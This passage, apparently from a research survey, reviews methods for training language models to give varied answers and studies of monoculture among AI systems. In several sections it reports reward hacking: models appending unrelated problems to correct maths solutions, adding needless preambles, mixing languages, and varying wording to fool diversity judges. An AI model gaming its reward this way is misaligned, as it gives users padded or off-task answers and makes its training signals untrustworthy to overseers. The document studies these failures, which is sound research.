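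Chen and colleagues also trained small models on Dolly and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured quality by a reward model's score on Dolly and by the share of problems solved on GSM8K.

| Training reward | Dolly: distinct four-word runs | Dolly: one answer | Dolly: best of ten | GSM8K: distinct four-word runs | GSM8K: one attempt | GSM8K: any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
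| Quality only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Quality and entropy | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Quality and determinant (DQO) | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |

The clearest benefit is in mathematics, where the model solved 3.3 percentage points more problems within ten attempts than with the quality reward alone, with almost no loss of accuracy on the first attempt. The entropy bonus did slightly better on GSM8K but clearly made the answers on Dolly worse. DQO's lead in quality on Dolly is less certain, because the paper gives 5.92 for this setting in one place and 6.56 in another, a difference larger than the lead. The scores also appear to come from the same reward model that trained DQO, not from a held-out judge.

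In a small study, people compared the diversity of DQO's answers with the baseline's on 18 prompts, and on average favoured DQO on 17. A language model used as a judge mostly agreed, but much of the evidence it cited for its verdict on the mathematics answers was phrasing, such as "Let's denote the total number". Differences in phrasing are weak evidence that answers take different approaches. A later audit of DQO and DIVER, covered in the next section, examined approach-level diversity directly.

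### Correct answers with something else attached

Chen and colleagues used a reward model to score each whole solution for the GSM8K results above. In mathematics, the reward more often comes from a program that checks only the final answer. A model trained with DQO on that kind of reward learned to append random text to correct solutions. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about the sum of the powers of 5.

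Adding random text to correct solutions can raise their total reward. Four copies of the same correct solution earn 0.22 each for diversity. If each copy ends with different random text, the embeddings move apart and the diversity reward can approach 0.69, while the checker still gives full credit. Solving the problem in a different way could earn a similar bonus, but it is harder and risks getting the answer wrong.

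Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that unrelated text would earn less reward. The model exploited this version too. After correctly adding up the hours that a man named Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it added a second problem of its own about walking Bobby's dog after meals. Embedding similarity can detect that a text is on roughly the same subject as the prompt, but not that part of the text answers a different question.

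The exploit didn't appear when a reward model read the entire response, because the padding then lowered the quality score. Using a reward model this way is the simplest defence, but it gives up the main advantage of mathematics, that a program can reliably check the answer. Reward models also make errors, and rewarding diversity gives the system being trained another incentive to find them.

### Capping the bonus and paying it only for correct answers

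DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, still uses a program to check answers and gives a diversity bonus only to correct ones. It caps the bonus and reduces its weight as training proceeds. One version of the bonus measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with the other answers in its group. Another measures the share of an answer's formulas that occur in no other answer.

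In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on the more varied groups of answers scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on tests of other subjects than a model trained on the less varied ones. In the main experiment, a version of DIVER that combined both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a similar method without the bonus. On other subjects it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved half of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, which was two more (6.7 points) than a method that preserves entropy.

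Restricting the bonus to correct answers was essential, because giving it for every answer produced the long, inaccurate responses described earlier. A length penalty kept the responses shorter but didn't restore the incentive to be right, and accuracy stayed poor. Length was therefore only one way to exploit the bonus.

The paper also includes a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't seem to cover this case. It relies on a classical result about rewards that cancel out over a complete attempt. DIVER's bonus doesn't cancel out, because it leaves behind the diversity of the finished answer, which varies between answers. A large enough bonus could even make a wrong but unusual answer score higher than a correct one, so the cap and the correctness condition have to prevent this.

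Neither of these prevents the padding that DQO's model learned to add, since its padded answers were correct. Irrelevant formulas after the solution would count as new, and the same formula with its variables renamed might too. The cap limits the reward for padding, and the falling weight reduces that reward later in training, which may be why the researchers report no such problem.

### Scaling the reward of above-average samples

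He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained a model to generate images, a task where no program can check whether an output is good. One of their rewards came from a program that reads the text in an image. Ordinary training produced legible lettering on noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

Their diversity rule starts from an image's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for its group of 24 images. If the advantage is positive, they multiply it by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If it is negative, they leave it unchanged. A bad image gains nothing from being unusual, and nobody has to choose a weight for a separate diversity term. But because the distance is often below 1, the rule works largely by reducing the reward for near-duplicates. Two identical images would get no positive advantage, however good they were,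 so the rule would work badly for questions with a single right answer.

In a task that rewarded images for showing the correct number and positions of objects, ordinary training reduced measured diversity from 21.84 to 15.6. Diversity was 19.98 with GARDO without its diversity rule and 24.95 with the full method. The task score was 0.95 in all three cases. Besides the diversity rule, GARDO applies the drift penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look suspiciously high compared with the ratings of two other reward models, and it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

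Some reward hacking remained with the full method. A held-out judge of image quality scored the original model at 9.70, ordinary training at 6.73 and the full method at 9.27. The training reward determines which images count as above average, so an image with a new kind of artefact that inflates its reward can also receive the extra credit for being different. The diversity scores are weaker evidence than the quality scores because they apparently use the same image features as the training rule.

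### A quality gate with penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, combines more of these protections than the other methods. Its method, MoDA, gives one language model six numbered roles, with prompts such as "You are role 3", and has each role answer the same question. MoDA gives each role a diversity reward based on the distance between its answer and the closest of the other five, so one outlier can't raise the reward for five near-copies. Without a role prompt, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which is what most factual questions need.

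The diversity reward passes through a quality gate. Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model to every prompt, and the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores, and $a$ sets how strict the gate is. An answer below the threshold gets no diversity reward. Separate penalties apply to excessive length, switching to another language, and faulty formatting. If the five scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $a$ were 0.5, the threshold would be 3.5, so an answer noticeably worse than the original model's average could still pass. The diversity reward has 100 times the weight of the quality reward, so once an answer has passed, the model gains much more by making it different than by making it better.

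The gate's effect is easiest to see when the researchers remove it. Accuracy here is the average over seven general tests, and distance is the mean embedding distance between answers to open-ended questions:

| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, role prompts only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
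| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Gated diversity, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Simply adding the two rewards works at a weight of 1 and fails completely at 10. With the gate, a weight of 100 still works. This is strong evidence for quality gates, because anyone judging by the last column alone would choose one of the two variants that had almost stopped giving correct answers.

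After longer training, the distance between answers reached 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model and 0.274 for DivPO. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original gave about 18. Accuracy without roles was 73.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from three of the seven tests. The original model had scored only 22.2% on one of those three, so part of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better knowledge.

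The results are more worrying when the model reasons before it answers. The distance then rose to 0.909, close to the level at which the ungated models had collapsed. Answers to the same question normally share a subject, so such a high average suggests that many were off topic. General accuracy stayed about the same, but it was measured without the model's roles. On NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both good and new, the distance tripled while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

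The training setup also failed to prevent several exploits. The reward model gives long answers higher scores, and one trained model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its replies with needless preambles. Its NoveltyBench score fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the preambles raised it to 3.30, so they explain less than half of the loss. The same model mixed languages so often that the researchers had to raise the penalty for language mixing at least a hundredfold, and such penalties only cover exploits that someone has already noticed.

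Other failures are harder to write a penalty for. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These four titles are similar even though training had rewarded the model for giving different answers, and a recent crime novel such as *The Night Fire* is a weaker answer than *To Kill a Mockingbird*. When asked for a cocktail made with rum, some roles offered drinks they had apparently invented, such as the "Midnight Mallard".

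## Rewarding differences that a judge recognises, and matching a target distribution

Embeddings measure how far apart two texts are, but someone who asks for another suggestion wants one that differs in substance. A developer can therefore use a second model, a judge, to identify which answers differ in substance, and base the diversity reward on its judgements. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called Darling.

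### A classifier that groups equivalent answers

For general prompts, Darling's judge is a small classifier trained on 1,000 of NoveltyBench's human-labelled pairs of answers. Its labels matched the human labels on 78% of the remaining pairs, more than GPT-4o's or o1-mini's did. During training, the language model writes eight answers to each prompt. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that the classifier labels as different from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

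Suppose a group contains four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes have a diversity of 1. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores because they are on different scales, so adding them could let one outweigh the other. Adding them after putting them on a common scale worked almost as well.

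They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table gives results for the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters. The two win rates show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
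|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality times diversity, with rescaling | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Darling (quality times diversity, without rescaling) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

"Rescaling" is a step in the standard training algorithm that divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When eight answers are about equally good, it turns tiny and mostly random differences in their scores into large ones. Darling leaves this step out, but the paper mainly compares it with quality-only training that keeps it. Darling's lead over quality-only training shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6 on AlpacaEval and from 7.7 to 0.7 on Arena-Hard when both leave out rescaling. Its lead in diversity hardly changes. Darling therefore seems to keep the variety of the original model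 without lowering quality, but there is less support for the claim that it also makes the answers much better.

The classifier does better than a measure of wording. When Li and colleagues instead rewarded four-word runs that occur in no other answer, quality was similar but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. However, NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human labels as Darling's, so its diversity scores aren't a fully independent test, and the two classifiers probably share some mistakes.

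In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need to hear the model's whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long list of reasons the user hadn't wanted. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, though someone looking for a second shop would probably disagree.

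For mathematics, Darling used another classifier, trained on Llama 3.3 70B's labels of whether pairs of solutions used the same strategy. On four competitions, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 26.9% of problems at the first attempt after training with Darling, compared with 23.4% after quality-only training. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% with Darling and 53.4% with quality-only training. A reward for different wording lowered first-attempt accuracy to 22.5%, and the model often earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

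### Scoring a whole set of attempts

Darling still gives each answer its own reward, and a wrong solution to a maths problem gets nothing. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, instead score a set of $n$ attempts together and give every attempt in the set the same credit:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(y_i)\Big)\, d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

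Here $r$ is the reward for an attempt, and $d$ is the share of attempts that are distinct. A failed attempt can earn credit by adding variety to a set in which others succeed. This is meant to keep a model trying strategies that don't work yet.

Their first experiments needed no judge, because the agents moved through simulated rooms and two attempts counted as different if they visited different rooms. When the task was to walk to a named object, agents trained this way succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% and 73.0% for two standard algorithms. When the researchers moved the starting point to other rooms, the new method succeeded 60.6% of the time and the best competing method 41.3%. On two of the five tasks, a competing method with an exploration bonus did slightly better in the ordinary test.

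*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a small judge model sorts them by strategy. The algorithm then forms smaller sets from the eight and scores each set. A solution's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

With sets of four, four correct solutions that share a strategy score $1 \times 1/4 = 0.25$. Replacing one of them with a wrong attempt at a new strategy raises the score to $3/4 \times 2/4 = 0.375$. An ordinary diversity bonus with a weight of 0.5 can't encourage a wrong attempt once the model solves a problem more than half the time, because even the largest possible bonus no longer makes up for being wrong. But the product also gives 0.25 to a set with one correct solution and three wrong ones that each use a different new strategy,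 the same score as four correct solutions that share a strategy. A judge that mistakes nonsense for a new strategy would therefore do more harm here than under a rule that rewards only correct answers.

Poly-EPO raised the share of competition problems solved within a given number of attempts by up to 20%. The number of strategies among correct solutions also rose during training, but the same judge counted the strategies and set the reward. Stronger evidence comes from a task of finding two numbers that satisfy an equation, because a program can check whether two answers use different numbers. On this task and a multiplication task, the method found more than five times as many kinds of correct answer as quality-only training. Orney and colleagues list reward hacking of the judge as a limitation.

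*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious set-level method. It gives wrong solutions no reward and keeps the group's total reward fixed, but moves some reward from correct solutions that resemble one another to correct solutions that don't. With the diversity setting at 1, two identical correct solutions and one wholly different one would receive 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16 instead of 1 each. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, 8 points more than one trained with a strong quality-only method. But the method measures difference with embeddings, so adding irrelevant text to a correct solution could still shift reward to it from the others.

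### Do the solutions take different approaches?

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether models trained for diversity solve problems in more ways. They define approach-level diversity as variety in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (such as algebra and geometry), set up the problem differently, or rely on different ways of viewing it.

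The researchers collected human judgements on 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees did the labelling, with two people independently labelling each pair. The two labels agreed for 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people with technical training often disagree about what counts as a different approach.

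Standard diversity measures matched these labels poorly. In one case, two solutions used the same method with different algebra, while a third used another method but similar notation. Both word overlap and embedding distance rated the two solutions with the same method as more diverse than a pair with different methods. Part of the problem is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they all restate the question and present the answer in similar ways.

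Paraphrasing causes further errors. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. After these small changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches. A model rewarded for distance could therefore get a higher reward by rewriting its equations than by finding a new method.

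To count approaches on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups. It matched the final human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 labels on which both people had agreed but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, so its counts are much more reliable for clear differences than for subtle ones.

### Auditing DQO and DIVER

Lee and colleagues then trained small models with DQO, which rewards embedding distance, and with two versions of DIVER, which reward differences in wording or in equations. They estimated how many approaches 16 correct solutions to the same problem would contain:

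| Training | 3 billion parameters, average of three runs | 7 billion parameters, one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Quality only | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.75 | 1.57 |

All the trained models used fewer approaches than the original. The diversity rewards made no clear difference for the smaller model compared with quality-only training. They seem to have made things worse for the larger model, although a single run is weak evidence.

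DIVER had nevertheless kept up the scores it was rewarding. Its textual diversity is the average difference in wording over all pairs of solutions, which one can write as

$$\alpha\, m_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\, m_{\text{different}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that take the same approach and the two $m$ terms are the average differences within and across approaches. The score can rise because $m_{\text{same}}$ rises, because $m_{\text{different}}$ rises, or because $\alpha$ changes. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, greater variation within the same approach produced 80.6% of the gain. If most pairs already shared an approach, as the low counts suggest, any general change in wording would show up mainly there. Either way, the model was mostly writing the same few methods in more varied ways.

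The lost approaches would have been useful. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told models which approach to follow and took the most common final answer from 16 solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model was right on 58.1% of problems when all 16 solutions followed one approach, and on 64.9% when they covered four. But the model has to be able to carry out the alternatives. Teaching a model to look for several approaches raised its accuracy by 11.7 points on problems where it could follow them. On 30 problems where it couldn't, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

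### Using the judge as the reward

Since GPT-5.2 was reasonably good at recognising approaches, Lee and colleagues next rewarded approach-level diversity directly. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, as the judge, with the same instructions. The judge groups the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of size $n$ gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight solutions with one approach earn a total bonus of 2.8, while two groups of four earn 4. Lee and colleagues also tried a smoothed version and a steeper one, $1/n$.

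GPT-5.2 served as a held-out judge, meaning that it had no part in computing the reward. The table compares the two judges' counts for the 3-billion-parameter model, along with its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems:

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
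| Quality only | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, diversity fell 18% according to the training judge and 38% according to the held-out judge. All three bonuses left the model with fewer approaches than quality-only training by the held-out judge's count, but the training judge found little difference. Most likely, the model learned to vary features that the training judge mistakes for a change of approach. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was slightly higher than with quality-only training in most cases.

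The experiment covers only mathematics and one small model, and the repeated runs for the audit didn't include the judge rewards. The judges also disagreed on the wording version of DIVER, for which GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 approaches and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.76. That gap is almost as large as the one between the judge rewards and quality-only training. Lee and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with either judge, and all three bonuses gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A larger model or a better judge might still do better.

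The choice of problems may also exaggerate the loss. The researchers counted approaches only on problems that every 3-billion-parameter model solved in at least a quarter of its attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that easier tasks with one dominant strategy lose the most diversity.

### Why Darling looks more successful

In mathematics, the two sets of results may not conflict. Li and colleagues measured diversity by the share of problems solved within many attempts, and Lee and colleagues found that this share can rise while the number of approaches falls. With DIVER's wording reward, for example, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 60.3% before training to 66.5% on average over three runs, while the number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.61. A model can solve more problems by carrying out its usual method in more varied ways, some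 of which avoid a mistake.

The judges also had different instructions. Darling labels two solutions as different even when they share a general approach, if they differ meaningfully in important intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues told their judge to merge solutions that differ only in how they carry out the same idea. Darling could therefore increase diversity by its own definition without increasing the number of approaches that Lee and colleagues would count. Using a held-out judge to count the approaches in Darling's trained models would test this.

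Darling's better results on writing tasks could be genuine. A judge can recognise the name of a shop or the subject of a joke more easily than the strategy of a proof, which is hidden among text that most solutions share. Darling's classifier also learned from human labels on the kind of answer it had to judge, while the Qwen judge relied on written instructions. But the results could also come from the overlap between Darling's training labels and its test, and telling these explanations apart would require new human ratings of the trained model's answers.

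Stories are a harder test than shopping suggestions because two stories can have different characters and settings but the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to preference data that implicitly favours certain patterns, which training then exploits and amplifies. A reader of one story wouldn't notice the loss of variety, and a judge that looks only at plot or wording might not either. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related point that embedding distance doesn't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving.

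### Matching instead of maximising

All these methods reward difference, so a model can increase its reward through any difference that the judge wrongly accepts. Matching a target distribution removes that incentive. If the target is the original model's distribution without its wrong answers, a correct solution followed by random text remains as rare as it was among the original model's correct answers, because producing more of it would move the model away from the target.

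FlowRL, the matching method introduced earlier, makes an answer's target probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, multiplied by its probability under the original model. Turning these values into probabilities requires their total over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate this total, $Z$, and minimise

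$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \beta r(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2.$$

This is zero when the model's probability for an answer $y$ equals its target. A larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence here, unlike in the penalised reward. FlowRL's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 10.0% higher than that of a standard reward maximiser. *GFlowRL* replaces the extra network with an estimate from the sampled answers, because training the network alongside a very large model was unstable.

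In practice, FlowRL doesn't quite match the distribution that its theory describes. Long solutions made training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. For answers of equal length, this multiplies the effect of the reward by the number of words or word fragments, so the target becomes far more concentrated on the highest-scoring answers. This matters little if a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, because all correct answers earn the same reward and keep their original proportions. With a graded quality score, the change could remove most of the variety that matching was supposed to protect. FlowRL also minimises the reverse KL, so the model is still penalised only slightly for dropping a rare correct answer.

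In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model write out a distribution in a single response. Asked about a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, it might list tuberculosis with 40% confidence, pneumonia with 30% and bronchitis with 30%. Its reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average of $(q_i - c_i)^2$, where $q_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is highest on average when each stated confidence matches how often that answer is correct. For a diagnosis that is right 40% of the time, a stated confidence of 40% gives an average penalty of 0.24, and a confidence of 100% gives 0.6.

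On a set of medical cases, the version without confidence ratings scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers drawn from a model trained to give one. It also used about 40% fewer words. But the first diagnosis on its list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%. Programs counted as different if their code had a different structure, which is a weak test because trivial changes to the code are enough to pass it.

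### Whose distribution?

In medical diagnosis, the target distribution is how often each diagnosis turns out to be right, and the stated confidences should match it. Many questions on which people want varied answers have no such standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes distributional pluralism, in which a model gives answers in the same proportions as a chosen group of people. If 60% of that group supports a policy, the model should support it in about 60% of its answers.

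Current training can move a model far from any such target. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that a version of the open model Olmo 3 trained to reason at length lost 78% of its diversity on questions about which people's values differ. It suggests this happened because the model learned from the outputs of only two other models, which couldn't represent the full range of views. Choosing those two models in effect meant choosing a distribution, even if nobody intended to.

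Choosing a population deliberately is fairer, but a country, the whole world and the users of a chatbot would give different proportions, and all of them can change over time. If a quarter of the chosen population believed something false, a model that matched it would have to assert the falsehood a quarter of the time. Developers would need to exclude factual questions, and people disagree about which ones those are. Giving every view an equal share wouldn't settle the proportions either, because splitting one view into two would increase its total share.

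Matching can also serve individual users badly. Someone who asks once gets one opinion drawn at random, and will almost never see a view held by 1% of people. Listing the main views with the share of people who hold each would be more informative, much as Puri and colleagues' model lists several diagnoses. However, the developer would still have to decide whom to survey.

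## Diversity among AI systems

Training one model to give varied answers doesn't make it different from other models. Many people and institutions may still rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike, a situation researchers call monoculture. People who keep reading similar answers may start to write and think alike, and systems with the same weaknesses can all fail at once.

### Similar answers from different companies

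In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, 50 times per question. They measured the similarity between answers by the cosine between their embeddings, where 1 means identical. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The similarity between models is more surprising than the similarity within one, because reward training narrows each model separately.

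How alarming these figures are depends on how similar two unrelated answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to different questions, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. They reanalysed answers from the original study and found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

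The models may also compare time to a river so often because people have done so since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the original answers and in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied that comparison, using 23 open models and 390 prompts in 13 languages:

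| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching between models closes about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues showed that length doesn't explain the result for a single model, but they didn't report the same check for different models.

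### When different mistakes help

Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and people go with the majority. If the systems err independently, exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the systems are copies of one another, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If a shared cause makes all three right or wrong together in half the cases, and they err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time, so half the benefit of independence is lost.

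Diversity has the opposite effect when one failure is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can ask ten chatbots and needs only one to comply. If each fails to refuse 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one complies is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. With ten copies of one chatbot, which all fail on the same requests, the chance is 1%. But ten independent systems would almost never all fail at once, while the copies would do so 1% of the time. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Diversity spreads them out, which helps only if the working systems can make up for the failed one.

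### Programs written independently

Engineers have long used the voting argument for safety-critical software. Several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

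The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, because the students found the same things difficult even though they worked separately. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these.

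In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

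Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average, slightly more than a single program. The benefit of voting therefore depends mainly on choosing programs that don't share a fault.

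### Shared mistakes in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

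Raw agreement would be a misleading measure here, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and every question has $m$ options, then

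$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 when they agree completely. Suppose two models pick the same option on 90% of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, expected agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, expected agreement is 81%, and the same observed agreement gives a CAPA of 0.46.

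Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another, because a judge will naturally approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

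High correlations between forecasters' errors are weak evidence of monoculture unless the events were predictable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

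### Hard questions or similar models

Models can fail together more often than their accuracy predicts because some questions are harder than others, even if their errors on each question are independent. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently. Each model is 80% accurate overall. A baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 68% of questions, but the actual figure is 76%.

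Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that includes each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it simply look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, these seemed almost independent, and the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. On the smaller leaderboard, they couldn't tell whether there was a monoculture. On the larger one, models clustered by developer and model family more than by what they were good at, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some monoculture.

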